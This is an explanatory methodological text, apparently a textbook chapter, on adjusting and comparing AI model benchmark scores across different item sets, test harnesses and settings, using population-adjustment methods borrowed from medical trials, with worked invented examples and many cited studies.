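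*HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checked Humanity's Last Exam, a widely used benchmark of 2,500 very hard questions. It confirmed 668 questions without changes, repaired 1,143 and classed 689 as uncertain. Eight leading models averaged 7 to 10 points more on the revised benchmark than on the original. On questions with an error in the wording or the official answer, the gain was 30 to 40 points. Human experts made the final decisions, but they used models' answers as evidence, which may have favoured corrections that models agree with.

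In the invented example, suppose that such errors lower the model's score on affected items by 35 points, and that they affect 5% of the model's own items but 20% of the rival's. The model's adjusted score would be about 5 points too high, enough to reverse the lead.

The developer can at least look for errors in its own set. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) used the results of 114 models on seven benchmarks to find items with suspicious patterns of right and wrong answers. Of the 200 most suspicious items, 95% had faulty answers. Some errors came from older datasets that benchmark builders had copied, so two benchmarks on the same subject can inherit different errors from different sources.

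Disagreement between models and the official answer is weaker evidence. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), an audit of cybersecurity benchmarks, flagged questions on which many models gave the same unofficial answer. An automatic check found that the official answer was wrong in 23.8% of the flagged questions it covered and right in 65.4%. A developer who deleted every flagged question would mostly remove sound questions that models find hard, which would create a new hidden difference in difficulty.

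Official answers can also become outdated. The questions from *DRBENCHER* depend on data from online databases, which can change after the program computes the official answer. Human reviewers judged 76% of the questions valid, and *DRBENCHER* proposes recomputing the answers from current data to catch outdated ones. If the competitor's set contains many old questions of this kind, the developer's model could lose points for giving up-to-date answers.

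### Exposure in training data

Contamination makes MAIC's adjusted score too high if the developer's model saw the developer's items during training but not the rival's. This could easily happen when a developer uses results on a public benchmark to predict its model's score on a private one.

OpenAI found signs of exposure in every leading model it tested on SWE-bench Verified. Models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could all reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some tasks. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter that the description did not explicitly specify, but GPT-5.2 recalled that a later version of the software had introduced it. If exposure explains all 31 successes, it added about 6 points to GPT-5.2's score on the 500 tasks.

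Running more tests does not reveal this problem. *Validity*, a textbook chapter from Stanford AIMS Lab, gives the example of a coding benchmark copied from a tutorial website. The benchmark's scores could be almost identical on every run, and the highest could still go to models that had memorised the site.

One possible check is to compare the model's results on items from before and after its training cutoff, separately for short and long tasks. A sharp drop on newer items would suggest that the model saw some of the older ones in training, although newer items may be harder for other reasons.

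If the rival model saw the rival items during training, its published 62% is itself inflated, and matching can't correct that.

### The rebuilt ImageNet test

The best-known case of a hidden difference comes from image recognition. For years, researchers used ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, to test whether models could identify objects. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built a new test set of 10,000 photos, following the original procedure as closely as they could. They took photos from the same website and a similar period, and gave online workers nearly the same instructions.

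All the models did worse on the new photos, usually by 11 to 14 points. The best one fell from 83% to 72%. The researchers suspected that the new photos were slightly harder. If years of competition had tuned models to the old test, the researchers would have expected those with higher scores on it to lose more on the new one. Instead, those models tended to lose slightly less, and the ranking hardly changed.

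The researchers had tried to control for this. For each photo, they measured the share of workers who agreed that it showed the object named in its label, and they chose new photos whose agreement rates matched those of the originals. They then built two more test sets from the same pool with different rules:

| Rule for choosing new photos | Average agreement | Change in average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
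| Match the original photos | 73% | −11.8 points |
| At least 70% agreement | 85% | −3.2 points |
| Highest agreement | 93% | +2.1 points |

All three sets covered the same categories, and the researchers had checked the labels by hand, but the choice of rule still changed accuracy by 14 points. Oddly, the matched set gave the largest drop, even though its agreement rate was slightly higher than the original photos' 71%.

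Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, traced much of the drop to the matching itself. The first team had generally shown each photo to only about ten workers, so the agreement rates were rough estimates. Engstrom and colleagues explain the problem with two piles of coins. Every coin in the first pile always lands heads, and every coin in the second is fair. Someone flips each fair coin ten times and keeps those that land heads every time, about one in a thousand. The coins kept have the same record as those in the first pile, but they will still land heads only half the time in future.

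The pool of new photos probably contained more unclear pictures than ImageNet, whose creators had already removed many. A high agreement rate was therefore more likely to be due to luck for a new photo than for an ImageNet photo with the same rate. When 40 workers judged each photo again, agreement averaged 85.2% for the original photos and 80.7% for the new photos meant to match them.

After correcting for this, Engstrom and colleagues estimated that 3.6 points of the 11.7-point drop remained unexplained, give or take 1.5. The rest came from differences in agreement that the first matching had missed. In a separate test with the first team's data, using five workers per photo instead of ten widened the drop from 12 points to 14, as expected if noise was the cause.

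The two teams also got different ratings for the original photos, with average agreement of 71% in the first study and 85% in the second. The second team paid its workers more and screened them for reliability. If a developer and its competitor use different reviewers, the same rating may not indicate the same difficulty.

### Matching on a noisy measure

The same problem affects MAIC whenever the developer matches on a rough measure of difficulty, such as an expert's rating or the time a few people took. Suppose each rating m is the item's true difficulty t plus a random error e:

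m = t + e

The *reliability* of the ratings is the share of their variance that comes from true difficulty:

r = variance of t / (variance of t + variance of e)

If difficulty is scaled so that the developer's items average zero, and t and e are normally distributed, the expected true difficulty of an item with rating m is r × m. With a reliability r of 0.6, an item rated 1 has an expected true difficulty of only 0.6, because raters tend to have overestimated the items they rated highly.

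Now suppose that the competitor's items are one unit harder on average. Random errors cancel out over many items, so the average rating in the competitor's profile is correct, at 1. MAIC gives more weight to the developer's highly rated items until their average rating is also 1. Because the weights depend only on the ratings, the average true difficulty of the weighted items is r × 1 = 0.6. The competitor's items are therefore still 0.4 units harder, even though the average ratings match. If each unit of difficulty lowers the model's solve rate by 20 points, its adjusted score is 8 points too high.

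A developer that knows the reliability could aim for an average rating of 1/0.6 = 1.67 instead of 1, which would bring the average true difficulty to 1. But this would make the estimate much less precise. If one unit is the standard deviation of the developer's ratings, 1,000 items have an effective sample size of about 370 when the target is 1 but only about 60 when it is 1.67.

An easier solution is to average three independent ratings of each item, which would raise the reliability from 0.6 to 0.82 and cut the remaining gap from 0.4 units to 0.18. Only the developer needs to do this, since the competitor's average is already accurate. The ratings have to be independent, though, and a language model that rates the same item three times may repeat the same mistake.

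### Predicting a score that the developer can check

The developer can test the assumption by using MAIC to predict a score that it is able to measure:

1. Choose a second benchmark that the developer can run.
2. Write a profile of it in the same form as the rival's, such as the share of long tasks.
3. Reweight the developer's own items to match that profile and calculate the adjusted score.
4. Run the model on the second benchmark and compare its real score with the prediction.

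Similarly, Phillippo and colleagues recommend that when there is no common comparator, drug companies should give evidence that they can predict outcomes accurately enough, along with a likely range for the remaining systematic error. They cite a critic, Hoaglin, who wrote that the results of one such comparison were "not worthy of consideration" without evidence that the adjustment had worked.

Suppose the developer predicts scores of 71%, 58% and 64% on three benchmarks, and its model scores 66%, 60% and 57%. The predictions miss by 5, 2 and 7 points, so a 4-point lead over the rival is well within the usual error. With 500 items in each benchmark, chance alone could produce a miss of about 5 points, so the developer would need several benchmarks, or larger ones, to estimate the systematic part of the error.

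The test is most informative if the second benchmark was built like the rival's. Accurate predictions for ordinary public benchmarks are little reassurance if the rival kept only items that strong models had failed. A developer whose items come from several sources can also run the test without new data, by predicting its model's score on one source from the model's results on the others. If a reference model has results on both item sets, those results can provide a further check.

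### Formal sensitivity analysis

Sometimes the developer suspects a specific characteristic that it has recorded but the competitor has not. Ren and colleagues developed a method for the same problem in medicine. The analyst fits a regression to the available records, including the characteristic missing from the other study, then assumes an average for that characteristic in the other study, simulates patients to match and predicts their outcomes. The analyst repeats the comparison for a range of assumed averages.

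They tried it on two treatments for advanced bowel cancer. They had individual records for patients who received chemotherapy plus panitumumab, a targeted drug, and a published summary for patients in another trial who received similar chemotherapy alone. They pretended that the summary did not say how many patients' cancer had spread to at most one site.

Adjusting for six other characteristics gave an odds ratio of 1.18 in favour of adding panitumumab (95% confidence interval 0.96 to 1.44), where 1 means no difference. The researchers then varied the missing share from 5% to 95%. The estimate always favoured panitumumab, but it was statistically significant only when the share was above 28%. They assumed that the seven characteristics together covered everything relevant, which a real analyst couldn't know.

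Ren and colleagues used regression because MAIC can break down at extreme assumed values. If the developer in the invented example assumed that 90% of the rival's tasks were vague, its 100 vague tasks would each get a weight of 9, and its effective sample size would fall to about 120. The developer can avoid this by keeping the MAIC estimate and applying a bias formula to it, as in the table of vague instructions. Ren and colleagues note that such general formulas work with either regression or MAIC.

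They also describe a version that assigns a probability to each possible value. If the developer considered every share of vague tasks between 10% and 30% equally likely, its lead would range from 4 points to −4, and its model would be ahead in half of the cases. The probabilities are difficult to choose. Reviewers could label a random sample of tasks from several public benchmarks of the same type, which would at least show how much the share of vague tasks usually varies.

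## Separating the model from the way it was tested

Even if two item sets are equally hard, a comparison can mislead when the two companies ran their tests differently. Faisal (2026) reported in *ARC Prize 2026* that in November 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with one set-up and 70.3% with another on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of puzzle games that come without instructions.

The set-ups differed in the *harness*, the software that passes each game state to the model and manages the model's memory. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published by the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, describes both versions. The standard harness is the same for every company's models, and a model carries forward only the notes it selects. The other version, the "provider adapter", uses memory features designed by the model's developer. For OpenAI's models, it keeps the hidden reasoning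 from one request to the next and condenses long conversations (OpenAI calls this condensing "compaction").

| ARC-AGI-3 score | Standard harness | Provider adapter | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% | 29.7 points |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% | 16.5 points |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% | 47.7 points |

The standard scores are from Faisal. Fable's 97.7% is from ARC Prize's *Results*, which doesn't name the harness. The score is almost certainly for the adapter, because it is far above Fable's standard score.

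Fable leads Astra by 11 points on the standard harness and trails it by 2 with the adapters. Comparing scores across the two setups could put Astra anywhere from 19 points ahead to 27 points behind. Astra's 2-point lead with the adapters is weak evidence because ARC Prize uses a single run for each score.

Adapter and standard scores are easy to mix up. The ARC Prize results page lists GPT-6 with an adapter score of 99.95% and GPT-5.6, released two months earlier, with a standard score of 7.78%. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the standard harness, so about 37 of the 92 points between the two entries come from the change of harness. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, led with the higher figure, and The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* criticised the company for basing its claims on it.

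### Why weights can't correct for the set-up

Suppose the developer in the invented example ran all 1,000 of its tasks with its own agent software, while the competitor ran all 500 of its tasks with something simpler. If the items are otherwise comparable, then:

adjusted own score − rival score = difference between the models + difference due to the set-ups

MAIC can reweight the developer's tasks, but the developer used the same software for all of them, so every weighted average includes the software's effect. Overlap fails completely because none of the developer's results come from the rival's set-up.

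Drug comparisons have the same limit. Phillippo and colleagues point out that reweighting patients can't adjust for how doctors administered a treatment, what they gave alongside it or whether patients switched treatments. These differences are "perfectly confounded with treatment", meaning they always change with the drug. If every patient on one drug received it in hospital and every patient on the other took it at home, the records can't separate the drug's effect from the hospital's.

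The developer can't use a correction measured on another model either. Subtracting Gemini's 48-point gain from Astra's adapter score would predict 52% on the standard harness, 18 points below Astra's actual result. The developer has to rerun its own model with a different set-up.

### Comparing models or comparing products

ARC Prize publishes both scores because they have different uses. The standard harness score compares models under equal conditions, and the adapter score shows how well a model does with the features its maker built for it. A researcher studying progress in AI may care more about the first, while a customer choosing between two services probably cares more about the second.

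*How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) argues for testing models as customers use them. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the benchmark's public games with the official harness. With retained reasoning and compaction, it scored 38.3% and produced about a sixth as much output. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after each move, so the model had to work out the game again every time. The harness also deleted the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI trains its models to work with retained reasoning and compaction, and uses both in its own products.

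OpenAI had an interest in the higher score, but its explanation is plausible, and ARC Prize's later tests of GPT-6 Astra also found a large gain. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that ARC Prize defended the official scores, arguing that leaving out provider-specific settings keeps comparisons fair. The article also describes a dispute over whether the harness was neutral or relied on an older OpenAI-style interface that lacked features of Claude's interface.

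Identical settings can still favour one model if its training happened to suit them. A developer that claims its model is better "under equal conditions" should say which conditions it means.

The settings that have to agree depend on the question:

| Setting | Which model is better? | Which product is better? |
|---|---|---|
| Agent software and memory | Same for both | Each maker's own, as customers get it |
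| Tools and web access | Same for both | Each maker's own, but with no access to the answers |
| Reasoning effort | Same limit on tokens or cost | A level customers can choose, with its cost |
| Prompt | Same for both | Same task, with each maker's standing instructions |
| Time limit | Same | Same |
| Number of attempts | Same | Same |
| Grader | Same | Same |
| Failed or excluded items | Same rule | Same rule |

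The last four rows stay fixed because they define what counts as success, and that standard doesn't become more lenient when a customer buys a better model.

A product comparison should also use something that customers can buy. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, built a harness called Schema, in which the model writes each game's rules as a program and checks them against what happens. They report 95.35% for GPT-5.6 Sol on the public games. This is good evidence of what a skilled team can get out of the model, but it doesn't describe OpenAI's product. Their 99% result used two Anthropic models, Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, so it isn't either model's score.

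The tested model may not be the one on sale. ARC Prize tested a preview of OpenAI's o3 in December 2024. When OpenAI released o3 the following April, it confirmed that the released model was a different version, according to an update to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub*.

### How far the other settings move a score

Reasoning effort, which controls how much a model thinks before it acts, can matter a great deal or hardly at all. ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra at six levels:

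| Effort | Standard harness | Cost | Provider adapter | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | $49,791 | 96.7% | $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5% | $38,166 | 98.0% | $21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6% | $48,090 | 98.4% | $19,285 |
| High | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% | $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | $37,317 | 98.4% | $18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% | $17,332 |

Changing the effort level changed the score by up to 45 points on the standard harness but by only 3 with the adapter, so a developer can't measure the effect of each setting separately and add them together. More effort doesn't always help, since Astra did twice as well with no reasoning as with a little. Effort is also a poor guide to cost, because the maximum level was the cheapest on both harnesses.

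More computation had a smaller effect on the o3 preview. ARC Prize reported that it scored 75.7% on ARC-AGI-1, an earlier set of puzzles, within the benchmark's normal cost limit, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computation.

A particular run may not follow the benchmark's written rules. ARC Prize's testing policy caps spending at $10,000 per run, but all 12 GPT-6 Astra runs in the table cost more. A developer should look for the settings used to produce the score it wants to compare, even if the benchmark has an official policy.

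Tools can change what a benchmark measures. ARC Prize turns off code execution by default, and it excludes web search because searches could leak its private puzzles. When ARC Prize let GPT-6 Astra run code in a separate test, the model wrote its own maze solvers and planning programs. ARC Prize treats those results as the combined performance of the model and its tools, partly because the people who set the human baseline had no such tools.

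Time limits lower the scores of slow models most. On OSWorld 2.0, a benchmark of computer tasks, OpenAI reports 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra at roughly 40 minutes per task and 65.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol at roughly 75 minutes. A one-hour limit would probably stop many more of Sol's runs than Astra's and widen the 7-point gap.

Prompts can change how a model approaches a task. ARC-AGI-3 rewards finishing a game in few moves, but OpenAI notes that the models aren't told this. A prompt that explained the scoring might make a model more careful with its moves. The size of this effect is hard to guess, so the developer should run a few hundred of its items with each version of the prompt.

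**The grader** includes both the method of checking answers and the scoring rule. ARC Prize says people can solve all the games in ARC-AGI-3, but OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48% under the official rule, which compares the number of moves with a human baseline. A developer that counted completed games would be measuring something different from the official score.

**Failed runs** can count as wrong answers or drop out of the total. ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* marks unfinished tasks as incorrect. ARC Prize sees more unresolved time-outs at higher reasoning levels, so technical failures don't affect all settings equally.

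Suppose that in the invented example, 40 of the competitor's 500 tasks crashed and the competitor left them out. Its 62% score would then mean it solved 285 of 460 tasks. Counting the crashes as failures would lower that score to 285 out of 500, or 57%. If the developer had already counted its own crashes as failures, treating the competitor's the same way would increase the developer's adjusted lead from 4 points to 9.

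### When the two sides count attempts differently

A score based on several attempts can be much higher than the score for one. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that the two people who tested the private ARC-AGI-1 tasks scored 97% and 98%, but together solved 100%. Willison lists an OpenAI result of 99.2% "within four attempts" for GPT-6 Astra on SRE-Bench, a test of analysing compiled software. If the attempts were independent and all the tasks equally hard for the model, it would need a success rate of only 70% per attempt to reach that score, because 1 − 0.3⁴ ≈ 0.992.

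In the invented example, suppose the competitor's 62% is based on one attempt per task, but the developer made two attempts at each task and counted it as solved if either succeeded. The developer's 90% on short tasks and 50% on long ones are then too high for this comparison.

Let q be the share of tasks solved in at least one of two independent attempts. The average success rate for a single attempt must lie between:

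1 − √(1 − q) and q

The upper limit applies if the model always solves some tasks and never solves the others, so a second attempt makes no difference. The lower limit applies if every task of the same length has the same chance of success, so a second attempt helps as much as possible. The range is 68% to 90% for short tasks and 29% to 50% for long tasks.

The developer doesn't need to settle for a range if it kept a log of every attempt. Suppose the log shows that the first attempt succeeded on 560 of the 700 short tasks and 120 of the 300 long ones:

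| Method of counting (invented) | Short tasks | Long tasks | Adjusted score | Lead over rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either of two attempts | 90% | 50% | 66% | 4 points |
| One attempt, lowest possible rate | 68% | 29% | 45% | −17 points |
| First attempt, from the log | 80% | 40% | 56% | −6 points |

The 4-point lead came entirely from the second attempt. If the competitor, rather than the developer, had allowed two attempts, the developer could give its own model a second attempt at each task and count the results the same way.

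Selective retries are harder to spot. Zeng and colleagues reran GPT-5.6 Sol at maximum effort on any game where it first scored below 80, then kept the higher score. This rule raises the average even if the model is no more likely to do well on the second run. Suppose a model is equally likely to score 70 or 90 on each game. With one run per game it averages 80, but rerunning every 70 once and keeping the higher score raises the average to 85.

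Other systems build repeated attempts into the software, for example by having a model revise its answer several times before submitting it. ARC Prize (2025) reported these "refinement" systems separately from ordinary commercial models, even when they were built on one.

### Aligning the settings

The developer can bring its own results into line with the rival's in six steps:

1. **Choose the question.** Decide whether the claim is about models or products, and say so when publishing it.
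2. **List both sides' settings**, including the exact version of each model. ARC Prize publishes its testing code and configuration files, which specify details such as the reasoning level and token limit. Other testers may disclose much less.
3. **Recount the saved results.** The developer can often change the number of attempts, the grader or the treatment of failed runs without running the model again.
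4. **Rerun the own model on the own items** with the rival's other stated settings. For a product comparison, keep the settings that customers get.
5. **Apply the same weights to the new results.** The weights depend only on the items' characteristics, so they don't change.
6. **Try the plausible alternatives** for any setting that the competitor hasn't stated, and report the range.

Suppose the competitor in the invented example says nothing about its agent software or reasoning effort. The developer originally used its own software at maximum effort. It now tries a minimal public harness and the default effort level as well:

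| Own model's set-up (invented) | Short tasks | Long tasks | Adjusted score | Lead over rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal harness, default effort | 82% | 35% | 54% | −8 points |
| Minimal harness, maximum effort | 86% | 43% | 60% | −2 points |
| Own software, default effort | 88% | 48% | 64% | 2 points |
| Own software, maximum effort | 90% | 50% | 66% | 4 points |

The developer can't say which model is better under equal conditions, because its model leads with two set-ups and trails with the other two. Reweighting to the rival's mix of tasks also widens the gap between the best and worst set-ups from 10 points to 12, because the set-up matters more for long tasks.

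Four unstated settings with two options each already give 16 combinations. To save money, the developer can test them on a random sample of its items, using the same sample each time so that differences between items don't obscure the effect of the settings. As with the list of characteristics, it should choose the combinations before seeing any results.

If the rival's agent software is private, the developer can't rerun its model under the rival's conditions. The developer may still be able to compare the two products, as long as both sides count attempts, grade answers and treat failed runs the same way.

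## Adding a reference model run on both item sets

An unrecorded difference in difficulty between the two item sets is hard to detect when each model has answered only one set. A third model with results on both sets can reveal it. Suppose the rival in the invented example also ran a freely downloadable model, the *reference model*, on its 500 tasks and reported a score of 34%. The developer runs the same model on its own 1,000 tasks, where it solves 70% of the short ones and 20% of the long ones. Reweighted to the rival's mix of 40% short and 60% long tasks, the reference model's score is 0.4 × 70% + 0.6 × 20% = 40%.

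| Invented example | Own items, reweighted | Rival items |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's model | 66% | Unknown |
| Reference model | 40% | 34% |
| Rival model | Unknown | 62% |

If tasks of the same length were equally hard in both sets, the reference model should have scored about 40% on the rival's tasks. It scored 6 points less. Part of that gap may be chance, but the gap suggests that the rival's tasks are harder in some way that the profile leaves out.

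An *anchored comparison* allows for this by comparing each model's advantage over the reference model:

(66 − 40) − (62 − 34) = 26 − 28 = −2 points

The unanchored comparison put the developer's model 4 points ahead, at 66% against the rival's 62%. The anchored comparison in effect lowers the 66% to 60%, subtracting the 6 points that the reference model lost, and so puts the developer's model 2 points behind.

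### What the anchor assumes

Let h be the change in a model's score that hidden differences cause when it moves from the reweighted own items to the rival items. The unanchored comparison assumes that h is zero for the developer's model. The anchored comparison assumes only that h is the same for the developer's model and the reference model. The errors are:

true lead − unanchored lead = h(own)

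true lead − anchored lead = h(own) − h(reference)

Phillippo and colleagues call the anchored assumption *conditional constancy of relative effects*. It means that the gap between the two models is the same in both sets among items with the same recorded characteristics. They recommend an anchored comparison whenever a common comparator exists. The alternative assumes that recorded characteristics alone are enough to predict success rates. Remiro-Azócar, Heath and Baio (2021) call this "a heroic assumption" in *Methods for Population Adjustment with Limited Access to Individual Patient Data*.

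In the example, h is −6 points for the reference model. If the hidden difference would lower the score of the developer's model by more than 3 points, the anchored result is closer to the truth. If it would lower the score by less than 4, the developer's model is really ahead. Analysts can't detect such a difference from the 66% and the 62% alone. *Anchors Away* (2026), a paper on medical comparisons, explains that without a common comparator, analysts can't separate the effect of a study from the effect of its treatment.

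The weaker assumption is still demanding. In *Effect modification in anchored indirect treatment comparisons*, Remiro-Azócar, Heath and Baio (2020) call it untestable because nobody has observed the company's drug in the other trial's patients. Likewise, nobody has run the developer's model on the rival's tasks.

In medicine, the anchor is usually a placebo or a standard treatment. It works because each trial assigns patients to treatments at random, which makes the groups alike on average, so a difference in their results reflects the treatments. A benchmark doesn't need randomisation because both models can answer every item. This holds only if both scores cover the same items, which they wouldn't if the reference model crashed on 40 tasks and the tester left those tasks out of its score but not the other model's.

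Randomisation and identical items make each of the two gaps trustworthy on its own set. Neither ensures that an advantage measured on one set will carry over to another, so we have to assume that it does.

### Which characteristics still need matching

An unanchored comparison has to match every characteristic that affects the success of the developer's model, but an anchored one doesn't need to match those that affect the developer's model and the reference model equally. For example, if both models do 15 points worse on C++ tasks, the share of C++ tasks doesn't change the gap between them.

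The characteristics that matter are *effect modifiers*, such as task length, which change the size of the gap. The developer's model leads the reference model by 20 points on short tasks and 30 on long ones, so its lead is 23 points on the developer's mix of tasks and 26 on the rival's. Without reweighting, the anchored result would be 23 − 28 = −5 points instead of 26 − 28 = −2.

Phillippo and colleagues advise matching all effect modifiers, including those that already have the same average in both sets, and no other variables. Remiro-Azócar and colleagues point out that if there are no effect modifiers, the ordinary anchored comparison without weights is more precise.

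As in an unanchored comparison, the rival's results need no adjustment, so only the gap between the developer's model and the reference model matters. The developer has item-level results for both models and can see how that gap varies between kinds of task, but it should still settle the list of characteristics before looking at those results.

This shorter list is safe for differences in percentage points, but not always for other ways of measuring a gap.

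### Percentage points or log odds

Statisticians often compare success rates in *log odds*, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the success rate. On this scale, the developer's model scores 1.07 above the reference model and the rival scores 1.15 above it, so the anchored result is about −0.08. Converting back to success rates again gives a predicted 60% for the developer's model on the rival's tasks.

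The scales agree here because the scores happen to lie symmetrically around 50%. In general, an equal shift in points is not an equal shift in log odds. A fall from 50% to 40% divides the odds of success by 1.5, a fall from 95% to 85% divides them by 3.4, and a fall from 12% to 2% divides them by 6.7. The choice of scale can even change the winner, as in this separate case:

| Second invented case | Own items, reweighted | Rival items |
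|---|---|---|
| Developer's model | 90% | Unknown |
| Reference model | 70% | 50% |
| Rival model | Unknown | 72% |

The developer's model leads the reference model by 20 percentage points, and the rival leads the reference model by 22. By this measure, the developer's model should score 70% on the rival's items and lose by 2 points. In log odds, the leads are 1.35 and 0.94, so the developer's model should score 79% and win by 7 points. Both calculations are correct, but they rest on different assumptions about how far a strong model's score falls on harder items.

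One argument for log odds is that success rates can't go below 0% or above 100%. If the reference model loses 20 points, the same shift would take another model from 15% to −5%. Phillippo, Remiro-Azócar and colleagues (2025), in *Effect modification and non-collapsibility together may lead to conflicting treatment decisions*, note that assuming constant differences can produce such impossible predictions.

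There is also some evidence from image recognition. *Accuracy on the Line* (2021) plotted models' scores on one test set against their scores on another. The points lay closer to a straight line in log odds than in percentages, especially when the models varied widely in accuracy. On the rebuilt ImageNet test, for example, R² rose from 0.98 with percentages to 1.0 with log odds. But a straight line isn't enough for the anchor, because the shift still depends on how strong the model is unless the line has a slope of 1.

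An advantage of percentage points is that they average simply. Suppose a reference model solves 50% of easy items and 20% of hard ones, while the developer's model solves 80% and 50%. The gap is 30 points on both kinds of item, and also 1.39 in log odds on both. On an even mix of the two, the models score 35% and 65%, so the gap is still 30 points but falls to 1.24 in log odds. Mixing the items changes the log-odds gap by 0.15, almost twice the developer's deficit in the main example, even though the gap is the same for easy and hard items.

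Remiro-Azócar (2022), in *Transportability of model-based estimands in evidence synthesis*, tested this with simulated drug trials in which patients' characteristics affected their outcomes but not the benefit of treatment. An anchored comparison without weights was almost unbiased for differences in averages. In log odds it was off by 0.20 on average, and its 95% confidence intervals contained the true value in only 82% of runs. MAIC roughly halved the error, to 0.11. A developer that works in log odds may therefore have to match everything that affects success and lose much of the benefit of the shorter list.

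Medical researchers disagree about which scale to use. Phillippo and colleagues recommend the one normally used for the outcome in question, usually log odds for yes-or-no results, but note that most MAIC studies don't do this. Remiro-Azócar sees practical advantages in simple differences. *Risk ratio, odds ratio, risk difference* (2023) likewise finds that only the simple difference separates a treatment's effect from the baseline, both overall and within subgroups.

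A developer should choose its main scale in advance and report results on the other as well. If the two scales give different winners, the comparison is inconclusive. The choice of scale matters less when the reference model is about as strong as the developer's own. If the two models had equal scores on the developer's items, both scales would predict equal scores on the rival's items.

### Whether hidden differences affect models equally

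Testing the assumption requires results from several models on two sets of items that differ in a known way. *RealSWE* (Kim, Gwon and colleagues, 2026) comes close to providing this. It rewrote 381 coding tasks to resemble real users' requests, which are usually casual and leave out details such as the desired behaviour, and ran seven models on both versions. All seven scored between 4.0 and 8.0 points lower on the realistic requests.

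Suppose the original tasks are the developer's, the rewritten ones are the rival's, and nobody recorded the change in wording. If DeepSeek V4 Pro is the developer's model, the other six can each serve as the reference model:

| Reference model | Its score, original tasks | V4 Pro's lead, original tasks | V4 Pro's lead, realistic tasks | Error of anchored prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.7 Plus | 50.1% | 3.8 | 2.4 | 1.4 points |
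| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 49.7% | 4.2 | 4.3 | 0.1 points |
| MiMo V2.5 Pro | 49.1% | 4.8 | 1.9 | 2.9 points |
| MiMo V2.5 | 48.4% | 5.5 | 5.2 | 0.3 points |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 42.1% | 11.8 | 9.2 | 2.6 points |
| MiniMax M3 | 34.1% | 19.8 | 15.8 | 4.0 points |

Without a reference model, the prediction for V4 Pro would be 8.0 points too high, and every choice of reference model reduces that error. Across all 21 pairs of models, the average error is 1.9 points with a reference model and 6.4 without one. Some of the remaining error is due to chance, since many of the scores have a margin of error of a point or two.

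The drops still differ between models when measured in log odds. They range from 0.18 to 0.33, which is nearly as uneven as the drops in points. The test is also fairly favorable to anchoring, because both versions used the same underlying tasks.

Larger differences between item sets leave larger errors. *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 731 public coding problems and 276 private ones from startups. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 42.7% on the public problems and GPT-5 scored 41.8%, but on the private ones they scored 9.1% and 15.7%. With GPT-5 as the reference model and no matching, an anchored prediction for Sonnet 4 would add its 0.9-point public lead to GPT-5's private score, giving 16.6%. That is far better than predicting 42.7%, but still 7.5 points too high. It would also put Sonnet 4 well ahead of Gemini 2.5 Pro, which actually beat it on the private problems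 with 10.1%. The public and private scores may come from separate runs, so this is only an illustration.

Two models' scores can shift by different amounts if one saw more of the test items in training. *Reasoners or Translators?* (2026) estimated contamination on a tax law benchmark at about 90% for Gemini 3 Pro and about 30% for GPT-4.1. These figures don't show how many points each model gained, but they make an equal gain unlikely. *CleanScore* (Opoku and Banahene, 2026) describes more direct evidence from GSM1k, a set of new school maths problems written to match the style and difficulty of the older GSM8K. Accuracy was up to 8% lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K for some model families, and almost unchanged for others.

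Exposure can make an anchored comparison worse than an unanchored one. Suppose the reference model in the main example had memorised some of the developer's tasks, and this explains its whole 6-point drop. If the developer's model had not memorised any, it would score 66% on the rival's tasks and beat the rival by 4 points, but the anchor would wrongly take 6 points off its score. If the reference model had instead memorised some of the rival's tasks, they would look too easy, and the anchor would make the developer's model's score too high.

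Rewording the tasks and rerunning the reference model is a weak check for whether it was trained on the test questions. When Opoku and Banahene deliberately leaked test questions into the training of four models, accuracy rose by 25 points on the leaked wording and by 19 on paraphrases that were not in the training data. Comparing the two wordings would reveal only about 6 of the 25 points.

The source of an item can matter too, even without leaked answers. HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can choose the best ending for a passage, uses text from the how-to site WikiHow and from ActivityNet, a collection of video descriptions. *Gaperon* (2025), a report on a family of English and French models, found that those models trailed others mostly on the WikiHow items. Two sets of HellaSwag items with different shares of WikiHow text would therefore show different gaps between the same two models,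 and readers could not tell why from a profile that listed only the items' subjects.

### Choosing reference models

The developer can use only reference models with published scores on the rival's items, but there may be several. Companies often test competitors' models on their own private benchmarks, as Anthropic did with its organic chemistry questions, and another developer could run the same models on its own chemistry questions. If no such score exists, the developer can ask the rival to run one more model. The rival may accept this more readily than a request for the items, because the score reveals nothing about individual items.

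A model with downloadable weights is the safest reference model, because both sides can keep and run the same file. A company can update or withdraw a model that it offers only through its own service. If the reference is such a model, both sides should record the precise version, and the developer should run it while that version is still available.

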